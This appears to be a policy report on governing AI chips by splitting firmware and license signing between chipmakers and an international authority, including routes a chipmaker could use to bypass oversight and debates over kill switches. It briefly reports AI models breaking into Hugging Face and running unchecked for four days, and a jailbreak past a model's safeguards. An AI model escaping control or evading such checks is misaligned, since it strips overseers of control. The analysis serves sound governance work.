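X-rays can show smaller features. In 2024, researchers imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a world record according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. They moved the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps and used a computer to combine the resulting patterns. However, they first had to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres across. According to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, collecting the data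 took 40 hours, but in theory it could take one hour.

The Paul Scherrer Institute says advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At 100 million, an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would cover about 800 square millimetres, or about 40 million pieces of the size imaged in the experiment. At one hour per piece, a single instrument would need more than 4,000 years to image the whole chip. One of Petrie's security blocks, with 40,000 transistors, would cover about 20 pieces and take about 20 hours. It is therefore realistic to image the place where the authority's key should be, but not to search the whole chip for another key.

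Electron microscopes are more practical for large areas, but they image only the surface, and a modern chip can have about 100 layers. To speed up the work, Baker and colleagues suggest taking each layer from a different copy of the chip, scanning several samples at once, and using machines with many electron beams. Splitting the layers between copies is risky if only some chips are altered. If an alteration shows up in only one layer and inspectors scan one layer of each sampled chip, the 63% chance of finding it falls to about 1%. Inspectors would have to scan every layer of every sampled chip or limit the search to a few components.

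A separate guarantee processor would make inspection easier because it would not need the newest manufacturing process. If the authority's key were in a 40 nm security chip, inspectors could use methods that have already worked in public experiments. But an older process would make the processor slower, which matters if all the AI chip's traffic has to pass through it.

### The nuclear precedent

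Nuclear inspectors have also had to rely on equipment that the inspected side could have tampered with. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) lists equipment validation among the methods that arms control uses against deception. An AI chip is harder to validate than a separate measuring instrument because the inspected side makes the chip and the chip reports on itself. Baker's remedy for chips in known data centres is similar to the one for new chips. Inspectors would choose a random sample and check it for tampering.

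The record of nuclear inspections is encouraging for declared items. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of treaty, although those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system focused on the nuclear sites that states had declared. It repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, so inspectors now also analyse information about undeclared sites, including tips from national intelligence agencies, and can investigate suspicious ones.

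The chipmaker declares where the authority's key is, so inspectors can look for it there. Finding a hidden key may depend on people as much as on microscopes. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as checks that work independently of the hardware. These checks would be most useful against a key that the chipmaker's managers had ordered, because several engineers would probably know about it. They would be less useful against a swap of two cells, which one person could make.

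## Whether the chipmaker could bypass the authority alone

A chipmaker can bypass the authority if it can make chips compute without a license from the authority or help from whoever holds the authority's key. Under Petrie's 2024 design, one ordinary firmware release is enough, because only the chipmaker's signature protects the file that contains the authority's public key. The chipmaker could sign a release that contains a different public key and issue its own licenses. It could also sign a release that doesn't require a license, or one whose meter never reaches zero.

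### Moving the check or adding a signature

Putting the authority's key in ROM or fuses stops only the first kind of release. To stop them all, designers have to move the check and the meter into hardware as well, or require the authority's signature on firmware.

| Design | Release with a different license key | Release with no license check | Release with a meter that never reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
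| Petrie, 2024 | Works | Works | Works |
| Key in hardware, check in firmware | Fails | Works | Works |
| Key, check and meter in hardware | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Authority countersigns firmware | Needs the authority's signature | Needs the authority's signature | Needs the authority's signature |

Petrie's 2025 security blocks put the key, the check and the meter in hardware. A guarantee processor with its own root keys would have a similar effect. Under arrangement B, either would prevent the chipmaker from bypassing the authority alone, without requiring the authority to read the chipmaker's code.

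However, such hardware protects only the license. If the chipmaker's firmware enforces a usage policy, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, the chipmaker could drop the limit in a new release and the chip would keep running on a genuine license. To prevent that, the authority would have to move the policy check into the guarantee processor or countersign the firmware. Under arrangement C, the countersignature protects both licenses and policies, provided that reviewers notice what the code does. An emergency release that needs only the chipmaker's signature would remove this protection for as long as it ran.

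The 2025 design is also weaker against a chipmaker than against a thief. Petrie mainly considers a secret private project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that may take part in designing and making the chips as a harder case. He relies on audits of the design and on taking apart a sample of finished chips to guard against a back door built into the blocks, such as a hidden key.

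Neither change helps with chips already in data centres. Their boot ROMs check only the chipmaker's signature, so even if the first firmware stage required the authority's signature on later code, the chipmaker could replace that stage. Revoking the chipmaker's key would block the replacement, but the chip would then reject the original stage too. The chipmaker could destroy its private key in front of witnesses, but it couldn't prove that no copy survived. The remaining remedy is a device outside the chip, such as the network card that Petrie and Aarne would convert into a guarantee processor.

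### NVIDIA's mining limit, 2021

In February 2021, NVIDIA introduced a limit on the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company hoped to stop miners from buying up the cards. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, NVIDIA told reporters that the limit was more than a driver feature because it required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

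In March, NVIDIA released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows preview programme. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that two technology sites soon found the RTX 3060 mining at full speed. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quoted NVIDIA as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and reported that the company had removed the driver.

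Removing the driver from NVIDIA's site did little good. Copies were already circulating, and the cards accepted them because the signature was genuine and had no expiry date. Smith expected miners to be able to use the driver indefinitely. The damage was smaller than it might have been because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other mining checks still worked.

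NVIDIA controlled all three parts of the handshake, so one company's mistake was enough to break it. A dishonest chipmaker could release the same kind of driver on purpose and call it an accident. Petrie expects a license check to be simpler than the mining limit because it doesn't have to recognise a type of work. That simplicity makes an accident less likely but does not hinder a chipmaker acting deliberately.

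Requiring a countersignature on firmware would not by itself have stopped driver 470.05, because a driver runs on the host computer. Under arrangement C, the authority should therefore refuse to countersign any firmware that lets a driver relax a limit. Otherwise it would have to review every driver too.

### Firmware on other processors

Several components of an AI chip and its board, including those for networking and memory, have their own firmware. The authority might countersign the main firmware while the chipmaker alone signs the code for a separate small processor. If that processor could write to the memory where the main firmware stores its meter, the chipmaker could sign code that refills the allowance.

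One remedy is for both parties to sign a list of all the firmware on the chip, like the manifest in Caliptra's subsystem mode. Another is to make the license check independent of the rest of the chip. Petrie's security blocks treat everything outside them as untrusted, including the on-chip processor that would carry licenses to them. Rogue code on that processor could hold up a license but not forge one.

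A signed list protects only against firmware that appears on it. The authority would learn from the chipmaker which processors exist, so it would have to check the list against the chip's design. Some of the code may also come from other companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names Micron, Intel and the chip manufacturer TSMC, as well as NVIDIA, among the suppliers that could introduce a vulnerability. A memory supplier that signs its own firmware is a third signer, which neither the chipmaker nor the authority controls.

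The guarantee processor can have the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with existing network cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro. If NVIDIA's usual key signed the firmware on a ConnectX card, NVIDIA would control both its AI chip and the device guarding it. The card would need separate root keys and a rule requiring the authority's signature. NVIDIA would still have designed the card, so the authority would have to inspect it as well.

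### Debug and repair modes

A chip with damaged firmware may be unable to start normally, so designers often provide another way to load a replacement. If this repair path checks only the chipmaker's signature, the chipmaker can use it to load firmware without the authority's countersignature, even if normal start-up requires both. The boot ROM should check both signatures on all code, however it is loaded.

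Debug access is harder to limit because engineers need it to examine faulty chips. The chipmaker cannot unlock it alone if each unlock requires signatures from both the chipmaker and the authority and applies to one named chip. But engineers with debug access may be able to switch off the chip's license check and keep using it. To limit this risk, the chip could blow a fuse that permanently disables its links to other chips before debug access is unlocked. Engineers could still diagnose the isolated chip, but it would not be useful for training a large model.

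Factories also need test modes, which they should permanently disable before a chip leaves the factory. A chipmaker could leave test modes enabled on some chips and blame a production error. Random sampling would probably catch this only if the chipmaker did it to many chips.

### Settings outside the signature

The chipmaker may be able to change how signed firmware behaves without a new signature if the firmware reads settings that aren't part of the signed code. These settings might come from fuses (such as Caliptra's switch for turning off version checks), a table on the circuit board, or instructions from the driver.

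In Petrie's 2024 design, a seemingly harmless setting that halved the speed of the meter's clock without slowing the compute units would make each license last twice as long. Comparing several clocks, as Petrie suggests, would catch this unless the same setting slowed all of them.

The remedy is to include the settings in the signed data, or at least a permitted range for each. Some settings, such as cooling limits, have to vary between boards or from moment to moment. For those, the authority has to make sure no permitted value weakens a check.

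### Identities that only the chipmaker certifies

In Petrie's 2024 design, each chip signs its attestation reports with its own private key, and the chipmaker keeps the list of matching public keys. The chipmaker could add a public key that belongs to no chip. An ordinary computer holding the matching private key could then send reports that looked genuine for a chip that did not exist or was not doing what the reports described.

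The chipmaker could also give two chips the same ID. Each chip keeps its own record of used licenses, so one license would work on both. If the factory put 100,000 licensed IDs on 200,000 chips, the authority's records would balance but miss half the chips. A countersignature on firmware does not prevent this, because IDs go into the chips during manufacture.

Several measures would help prevent the chipmaker from using duplicate chips to bypass the authority. Each chip could generate its own key, and the authority could certify the public half at the factory and refuse duplicates. Including a nonce in each license would also stop two chips from sharing it. Location checks could reveal duplicates, since the same ID might reply within 10 milliseconds to servers 5,000 kilometres apart, which one chip could not do.

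None of these measures detects an extra chip that never contacts the authority and needs no license. To find such chips, inspectors would have to count chips as they left the factory and compare the total with the number of certificates issued.

### AMD's microcode flaw

A flaw in the code that checks signatures can make it irrelevant who holds the keys. AMD's processors use microcode, low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. AMD can patch it, and code in the processor's ROM is supposed to load only patches that AMD has signed.

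Google researchers reported a flaw in that check on 25 September 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), AMD fixed it on 17 December and the two companies disclosed it on 3 February 2025. AMD said an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP, its protection for customers' virtual machines.

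The researchers loaded patches that AMD had not signed and showed that they could forge signatures for arbitrary patches, according to a June 2025 AMD bulletin that the server maker MiTAC passed on in its *Security Center* (2025). AMD added that it had received no reports of real attacks. The flaw affected five generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the Linux distributor Ubuntu. A complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

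Under arrangement C, a similar flaw could defeat both signatures if the boot ROM used the same faulty routine to check each one. The chipmaker would be well placed to exploit the flaw because it would know the ROM better than anybody, and outside researchers would normally report the flaw to it first. In AMD's case, the fix came 83 days after the report, and the public learned of the problem 48 days after that. A chipmaker that used a flaw during such a period would not have to sign anything, so its signing records would show nothing unusual.

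The authority could reduce the risk by using a different signature scheme from the chipmaker's and checking its signatures with separately written code. It could also require the chipmaker to report flaws to it immediately. Petrie recommends building several kinds of security block into each chip, each using different cryptography, so that one flaw does not defeat all of them.

Later firmware can sometimes work around a boot ROM flaw in chips already sold, but only if owners install it. AMD's attestation report shows a customer whether a machine has the fix, but an owner can refuse to send the report.

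### New chips without the mechanism

A chipmaker could also leave the license check out of its next product. That chip would run without the authority's signature, whatever the signing rules. Only laws and inspections can prevent this.

The supply chain makes such laws more practical for AI chips than for most products. CNAS argues that only a few countries would have to coordinate, and suggests American diplomats start with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the member states would make all the latest AI chips, so they could require security features in every one. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could target them without affecting much else.

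The chipmaker's home government could still exempt chips for its own use, and chips below the legal threshold would remain outside the system. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could also divert AI chips before the factory attaches it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is harder when the same mask prints both the processor and the AI chip.

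### When a government orders a company to sign

A chipmaker's home government may order it to bypass the authority, even if the company is willing to respect it. The best-known test of such an order involved Apple. After a shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI obtained a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could permanently block access to its data after ten wrong passcodes.

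On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked iPhone. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) allowed Apple to do this by supplying a signed software file tied to that phone's unique ID. The FBI would load the file through a recovery mode, and the software would disable automatic erasure and let agents try passcodes electronically without extra delays between attempts.

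The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) said that only Apple could help because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Three days later, the department's *Apple iPhone Access Motion to Compel* (2016) argued that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply", so it should have to obey the order.

Apple replied that the software would create a back door that others could exploit. The government told the court on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple, and the judge cancelled the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. In a New York case, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request on 29 February, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Somebody supplied the passcode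 for that phone while the government was appealing. Neither case settled whether an American court can compel a company to sign software.

The Justice Department's argument would apply to a chipmaker under arrangement B if the firmware checks the licenses, because the chips run only firmware the chipmaker signs and the chipmaker could write a release without the check. A government could ask for a release tied to the IDs of chips in its own data centres, so other countries' chips would not receive it.

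A second signer weakens this argument. Under arrangement C, the chipmaker could truthfully say that its signature alone was not enough. Under arrangement B with a hardware check, the chipmaker could supply new firmware but not a license. A court might still order the chipmaker to sign its part, but the government would also need the authority's signature.

How easily the chipmaker's home government could obtain both signatures depends on where the authority keeps its key. If all the authority's signing machines and staff were in that country, the government could put pressure on both signers. If a signature required approval from any ten of fifteen states, and each kept its share of the signing power at home, one government could not obtain the authority's signature by a domestic order.

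The home government could still order the chipmaker to hide a back door in code it submits for countersignature, keep quiet about a flaw, or build new chips without the mechanism. A government that could not compel both signers might look for a flaw instead. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone without Apple's signature.

### Public logs and reports to outsiders

If a design cannot stop the chipmaker from acting alone, a public log of signed firmware may still let outsiders find out. For each release, the chipmaker would submit the hash, version number and signature. The log's operator would arrange the entries in a hash tree and sign the digest at the top. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that digest. Proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

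The boot ROM could require this proof before starting any firmware. Under arrangement B, the chipmaker could then still sign a release without the authority's approval, but not in secret. Even if a government order forbade the chipmaker to talk about a special release, the release would still appear in the log. Neither Petrie's designs nor flexHEG specifies such a log, though Microsoft's signing service works on a similar principle, since it requires an entry in a record before it signs.

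The log's operator might show the chip one log and the public another. To prevent this, organisations from rival states could act as witnesses, each signing the top digest after checking that the new log only adds to the old one. The boot ROM would need the witnesses' public keys and a rule for how many must sign. Witnesses could then block updates by refusing to sign, so the rule should tolerate a few missing signatures.

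A log entry shows that a firmware release exists but not what it does. The authority would have to ask for the source code behind each entry and treat a refusal to explain one as a warning. To check whether a chip's firmware had been logged, a customer or inspector could compare the firmware hash in the chip's attestation report with the log, provided that the boot ROM had computed that hash.

An owner who had accepted a release without a license check would probably stop sending reports. The authority would notice that the chips had stopped applying for licenses, but with 30-day licenses this could take a month, long enough for 100,000 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If reports were due daily, the authority would notice they were missing after about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9% of the run.

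Better detection of one way of bypassing the authority may only push the chipmaker to another. Baker and colleagues reason that an evader would choose the part of a verification system least likely to catch them. If inspectors had a 95% chance of discovering a rogue release but a 20% chance of discovering duplicate IDs, the chipmaker would use duplicate IDs, and the system would have a 20% chance of catching it. Small violations of several kinds could also add up to a large one.

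### Routes under arrangements B and C

In the table, a route is closed if the chipmaker needs the authority's key or signature. If the chipmaker can act alone, the route is detectable when doing so leaves evidence that outsiders could find, and open when it leaves little or none.

| Route | B, license check in firmware | B, license check in hardware | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no license check | Detectable | Closed | Closed, unless reviewers miss a back door |
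| Release that drops a usage policy | Detectable | Detectable, or closed if a guarantee processor checks the policy | Closed, unless reviewers miss a back door |
| Firmware on another processor | Detectable if attestation covers that processor | Closed if the check trusts nothing outside itself | Closed for processors on the signed list, open for others |
| Debug or repair mode | Open | Closed if the mode cannot reach the check | Closed if every mode needs both signatures |
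| Settings outside the signature | Open | Closed if no setting can reach the check or the meter | Closed if the signed data limit every setting |
| One ID on several chips | Detectable | Closed if licenses contain nonces | Detectable |
| Flaw in the boot ROM | Open until somebody reports it | Closed, unless the hardware check has the same flaw | Open until somebody reports it |
| Hidden key in the silicon | Not needed | Detectable, with difficulty | Detectable, with difficulty |
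| New chips without the mechanism | Detectable by factory inspection | Detectable by factory inspection | Detectable by factory inspection |
| Government order to sign | Detectable | Closed for licenses | Closed, unless the same government controls the authority's key |

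## Who can disable or unlock a chip

If a chipmaker bypasses the authority, chips can run without oversight. Chip owners have more reason to fear that the authority will stop signing or lose its key, because every governed chip would then eventually stop working.

### Halt, fallback and permanent disablement

A licensed chip stops when its permission runs out, without anyone sending it an order. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" and prefers it because nobody can reliably send an off signal to chips in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. An owner who wanted to keep computing could also block the signal.

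| Kind of disablement | Trigger | What the chip can still do | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | The license expires | Start up and accept a new license | The authority |
| Fallback | The license expires on a chip with a baseline ruleset | Small or pre-approved jobs | The authority |
| Permanent disablement | A tamper circuit detects an attack | Nothing | Nobody |

A halt is temporary only if someone can still sign a new license for the chip. If every copy of the authority's license key is gone, an expired license can disable a chip as completely as a tamper circuit. A baseline ruleset limits the damage by keeping the chip partly usable even when no one can sign.

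### When a signer fails

The next table shows what happens when a signer refuses to sign, has its key stolen, loses its key, or colludes with the other signer. Nobody has published such an analysis for a chipmaker and an authority, so the entries are inferences from the start-up rules for each arrangement. They assume 30-day licenses with no spares and a license check in the chipmaker's firmware, which also holds the authority's license key. They also assume that the authority uses one key for everything and that the chips have no spare keys, emergency releases or baseline ruleset.

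| Event | Arrangement B | Arrangement C |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker refuses to sign | Chips carry on with old firmware, without repairs | Same as B |
| Chipmaker's key stolen | Chips escape control, because the thief can sign firmware with no license check | Chips carry on, because the thief also needs the authority's signature |
| Chipmaker's key destroyed | Chips carry on with old firmware, which nobody can ever repair | Same as B |
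| Authority refuses to sign | Chips stop within 30 days, unless the chipmaker releases firmware with no license check | Chips stop within 30 days |
| Authority's key stolen | Chips escape control, because the thief can issue licenses and loosen usage policies | Same as B |
| Authority's key destroyed | Chips stop within 30 days, but the chipmaker can restart them with firmware that contains a new license key | Chips stop within 30 days, and nobody can restart them |
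| Either signer colludes with the other | The two can free some chips and stop others | Same as B |

The chipmaker's refusal does little immediate harm unless the authority starts requiring a firmware version that the chipmaker won't write. In that case, chips stop working when their licenses expire, and the chipmaker and the authority can each blame the other.

Arrangement C protects chips better than B does if the chipmaker's key is stolen, but it makes recovery harder if the authority's key is lost. Under B, the chipmaker can replace the license key to rescue stranded chips, but it can also do this to bypass the authority. Moving the key and the license check into hardware, as C does, removes both abilities. A designer who wants an independent authority therefore needs another way to recover if the authority's key is destroyed.

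Collusion between the two signers is worse for owners than either signer acting alone. Together they could prepare a release that slows one country's chips or copies customers' data. The authority could then require that release in every new license, so owners would have to install it or stop using their chips.

### Protecting a key from theft and loss

Petrie recommends protecting the authority's key with encrypted backups in several places, strict physical access controls and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing the key. The backups partly conflict with the other precautions, since each one is another copy that could be stolen.

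Suppose the authority divides its signing power into *n* shares, and any *k* of them can produce a signature. A thief has to steal *k* shares. Somebody who wants to end signing has to destroy

*n* − *k* + 1

If signing a license takes ten of fifteen key shares, a thief must steal ten to sign one, while a saboteur can stop all licensing by destroying six. Raising the threshold to thirteen makes theft harder but lets a saboteur stop licensing by destroying three. With a threshold of eight, both attacks require eight shares. Blocking a license by refusing to sign takes as many members as the number of shares a saboteur would have to destroy. Backups can replace destroyed shares, but they don't help if a state decides to stop signing.

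In Petrie's scheme, each batch of chips has its own key, so smaller batches limit how many chips a stolen key can unlock. If a million chips are divided into 20 batches, a stolen key unlocks 50,000 chips, which at 10^15 FLOP per second each could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. With 200 batches, it unlocks 5,000 chips, which would need nearly eight months to do the same computation.

Smaller batches mean more keys to look after. If each key has a 0.1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is about 2% with 20 keys and 18% with 200. Batches limit the damage from a theft only if the authority stores their keys separately, because a thief who empties a single shared vault gets them all.

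The damage from a lost or stolen key depends on who owns the chips in its batch. If one data centre held a whole batch, a lost key would stop the entire site, and a stolen key would unlock a complete cluster. Mixing batches among customers, as Aarne and Petrie propose for catching altered devices, would spread the damage across sites. With 20 batches, a lost key would stop about 5% of the chips at each site, and a thief would have to gather the unlocked chips from many owners.

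### The hostage problem

If chips stop working unless their permission is renewed, anyone whose signature is required can stop all of them by not signing, and can demand something in return for signing. In their flexHEG paper, Aarne and Petrie worry that states could do this to one another.

If the signers are a chipmaker and an authority, the authority can stop the chips under both B and C by withholding licenses. If ten of the authority's fifteen members must sign, any six can do this by refusing. The chipmaker has much less power to stop the chips as long as firmware doesn't expire. If designers copied flexHEG's expiring firmware, the chipmaker could also stop the fleet by refusing to sign new firmware, for example to demand higher fees or a looser usage policy. It therefore seems better to let only licenses expire.

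Aarne and Petrie's model of whether agreements last shows why the hostage problem matters between rivals. Two blocs can keep an agreement, which each values at 1, or race to build AI. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither bloc gains by breaking the agreement as long as

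*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With their example values of *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. But suppose one bloc can bypass the controls on its own chips and freeze its rival's by refusing to sign. If that raises *p* to 0.9, the left side becomes about 1.2, and the bloc gains by breaking the agreement. The agreement would then be stable only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 26%. The model is crude, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, partly because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe.

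Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that a power to stop everything is desirable because advanced AI should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. A state that was falling behind could threaten a shutdown to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered chips for AI research, while chips that run finished models kept working under a baseline ruleset. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI services during a dispute about research.

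### Who should be able to extend a license

FlexHEG's remedy is the lifetime extension, which needs fewer signatures than new firmware. With only two signers, an extension would need one signature, so the designers have to choose which signer can grant it.

If the chipmaker could extend licenses alone, the authority could never shut down the fleet, but it could never enforce anything either. The chipmaker would keep extending its customers' licenses to protect its sales, and its home government could order it to do so. Letting the authority extend licenses alone would change nothing, because the authority is the signer most likely to refuse. That power would help only where firmware expires, since it would stop the chipmaker from using the expiry as leverage.

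Power over licenses is better held by a smaller group within the authority. Aarne and Petrie describe an extreme version, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. Disabling a chip then requires all of them to agree, which protects owners well. But each of these states could license its own chips indefinitely, whatever the others suspected it was doing with them.

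A compromise would give the authority a second key that can only extend. Ordinary licenses would need ten of fifteen members, while extensions would need five, so that eleven members would have to refuse before chips stopped. The chip would enforce three conditions on any license signed with the extension key:

- It lasts no more than 30 days.
- It keeps the usage policy and minimum firmware version of the license before it.
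- It is at most the second extension in a row.

Together, the extensions would give the members 60 days to settle a dispute. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the existing limits on training runs would have to stay in force. Members who wanted a shutdown could still get one by waiting 60 days. Allowing unlimited extensions would prevent that, but then any five members could keep an outdated policy in force forever. To enforce the limit on extensions, the chip would have to count them in memory that its owner couldn't reset.

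The extension key is another target for thieves, who would need only five shares to use it. However, they could use it only to keep a chip running for up to 60 days after its last ordinary license, not to loosen the chip's rules.

### The case for a switch and the case against

Supporters of licensing mostly want the option of stopping dangerous AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "off switch" as a coordinated world's ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. The switch might lead to a global moratorium, possibly lasting decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building such a switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He wants the technical,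 legal and institutional capacity to exist before governments find the will to use it.

Petrie adds a practical reason for building a switch into chips in advance. Companies put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where somebody may steal or divert them, and the risks could change quickly. For example, a leading laboratory might discover that a common way of training AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. It would then be too late to add a switch to chips that lacked one.

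The same mechanism gives owners' expensive machines a new way to fail. Petrie accepts this and makes it a security goal that nobody can exploit his circuits to block legitimate work, steal data or alter results. Owners would also want to know on what grounds the authority could refuse a license and how to appeal. If licenses last 30 days, the chips would stop before a two-month appeal ended.

Countries that buy chips they cannot make also worry that a foreign chipmaker could disable them. In *'Kill switch'* (2026), a newspaper column, the economic analyst Pranjal Sharma imagines export controls forcing a chipmaker to switch off the processors in a country's active defence system. An international authority would reduce the chipmaker's power to do this, but a buyer without a seat on the authority would still depend on decisions made by other countries. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller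 states could act together as one approver, which would give them a collective veto over new rules.

China has less reason than most buyers to trust an American signer. In November 2026, Chinese officials warned Washington that further limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Under arrangement B, a Chinese data centre would still run code that only an American company had approved. Arrangement C would let Chinese reviewers see that code if China belonged to the authority and the authority shared its access.

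Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to resist. A company known to be able to disable its chips would attract thieves and government orders to use that power, and foreign customers might look for another supplier. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly designed American chip-security rules could erode the trust that the country's semiconductor lead depends on.

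### Switches on AI models

Many of the "kill switches" that American politicians debated in 2026 would act on AI models rather than chips. A model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. The company that offers a model can withdraw it from customers and keep using its chips for other work.

The US government used this kind of power in June. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in a 12 June letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

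The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

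The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export-control law. He argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and define a process. The same argument applies to a chip authority, which could stop a company's work without sending a letter.

The order also shows how the two kinds of switch differ in precision. Anthropic could turn off two particular models, but it couldn't cut off two particular groups of users. A chip authority could refuse a license to one named chip, but that would stop everything running on it, including weather forecasts as well as forbidden training runs. A company can turn off a model only on servers it controls, so it can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. An expired chip license would stop the copy if it ran on a governed chip.

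Congress was meanwhile considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would create a broader power over AI companies. According to CyberScoop, it would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order leading laboratories to install controls that can slow, suspend or shut down their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, uses as its main example the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days.

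Expiring chip licenses would have done little in those four days. If 30-day licenses expire evenly through the month, only about 13% expire in any four-day period. Licenses are better suited to stopping projects that take weeks or months. In a fast emergency, somebody must be able to act at once, such as the laboratory, the cloud provider or the data centre operator.

In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that different parties control shutdown at different levels, from electrical power to software, and that each level has narrow and broad options. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network provider can block one address or many. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to know where the incident started, which measure would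 stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to confirm that it worked. A chip authority would know the IDs of the chips it had licensed, but usually not which of them were running a rogue program.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or what would justify it. Splitting the signing of chip firmware and licenses between chipmakers and an international authority partly settles who would order a shutdown, since the authority decides on licenses. The treaty or law that creates the authority would have to settle the rest.

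### The November 2026 dispute over NVIDIA's chips

In November, the debate turned to chips, mainly to tracking them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

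Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave a different account in an interview on 12 November. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. The claim rests on Foster's word, but it is consistent with what NVIDIA told Reuters about its Fleet Intelligence tool, which customers use to monitor their chips. The company said the tool could show which country the chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

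On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using NVIDIA chips remotely in foreign data centres, but the rule does not give anyone a way to turn off a chip.

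Sharma's column, published on 22 November, suggests that chipmakers can shut down chips through their tracking systems, but then explains that the data alone cannot do this and that somebody has to deliberately build the shutdown function into the hardware and software. Sharma also notes no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel admitting that it remotely disabled customers' chips over an export violation. NVIDIA is the only signer for its chips, so it could sign firmware that would not run, but an owner would still have to install it.

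| Measure | What it controls | Can it stop a chip from computing? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Verifying where chips are | No | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Monitoring chips at some foreign cloud providers | No | Announced |
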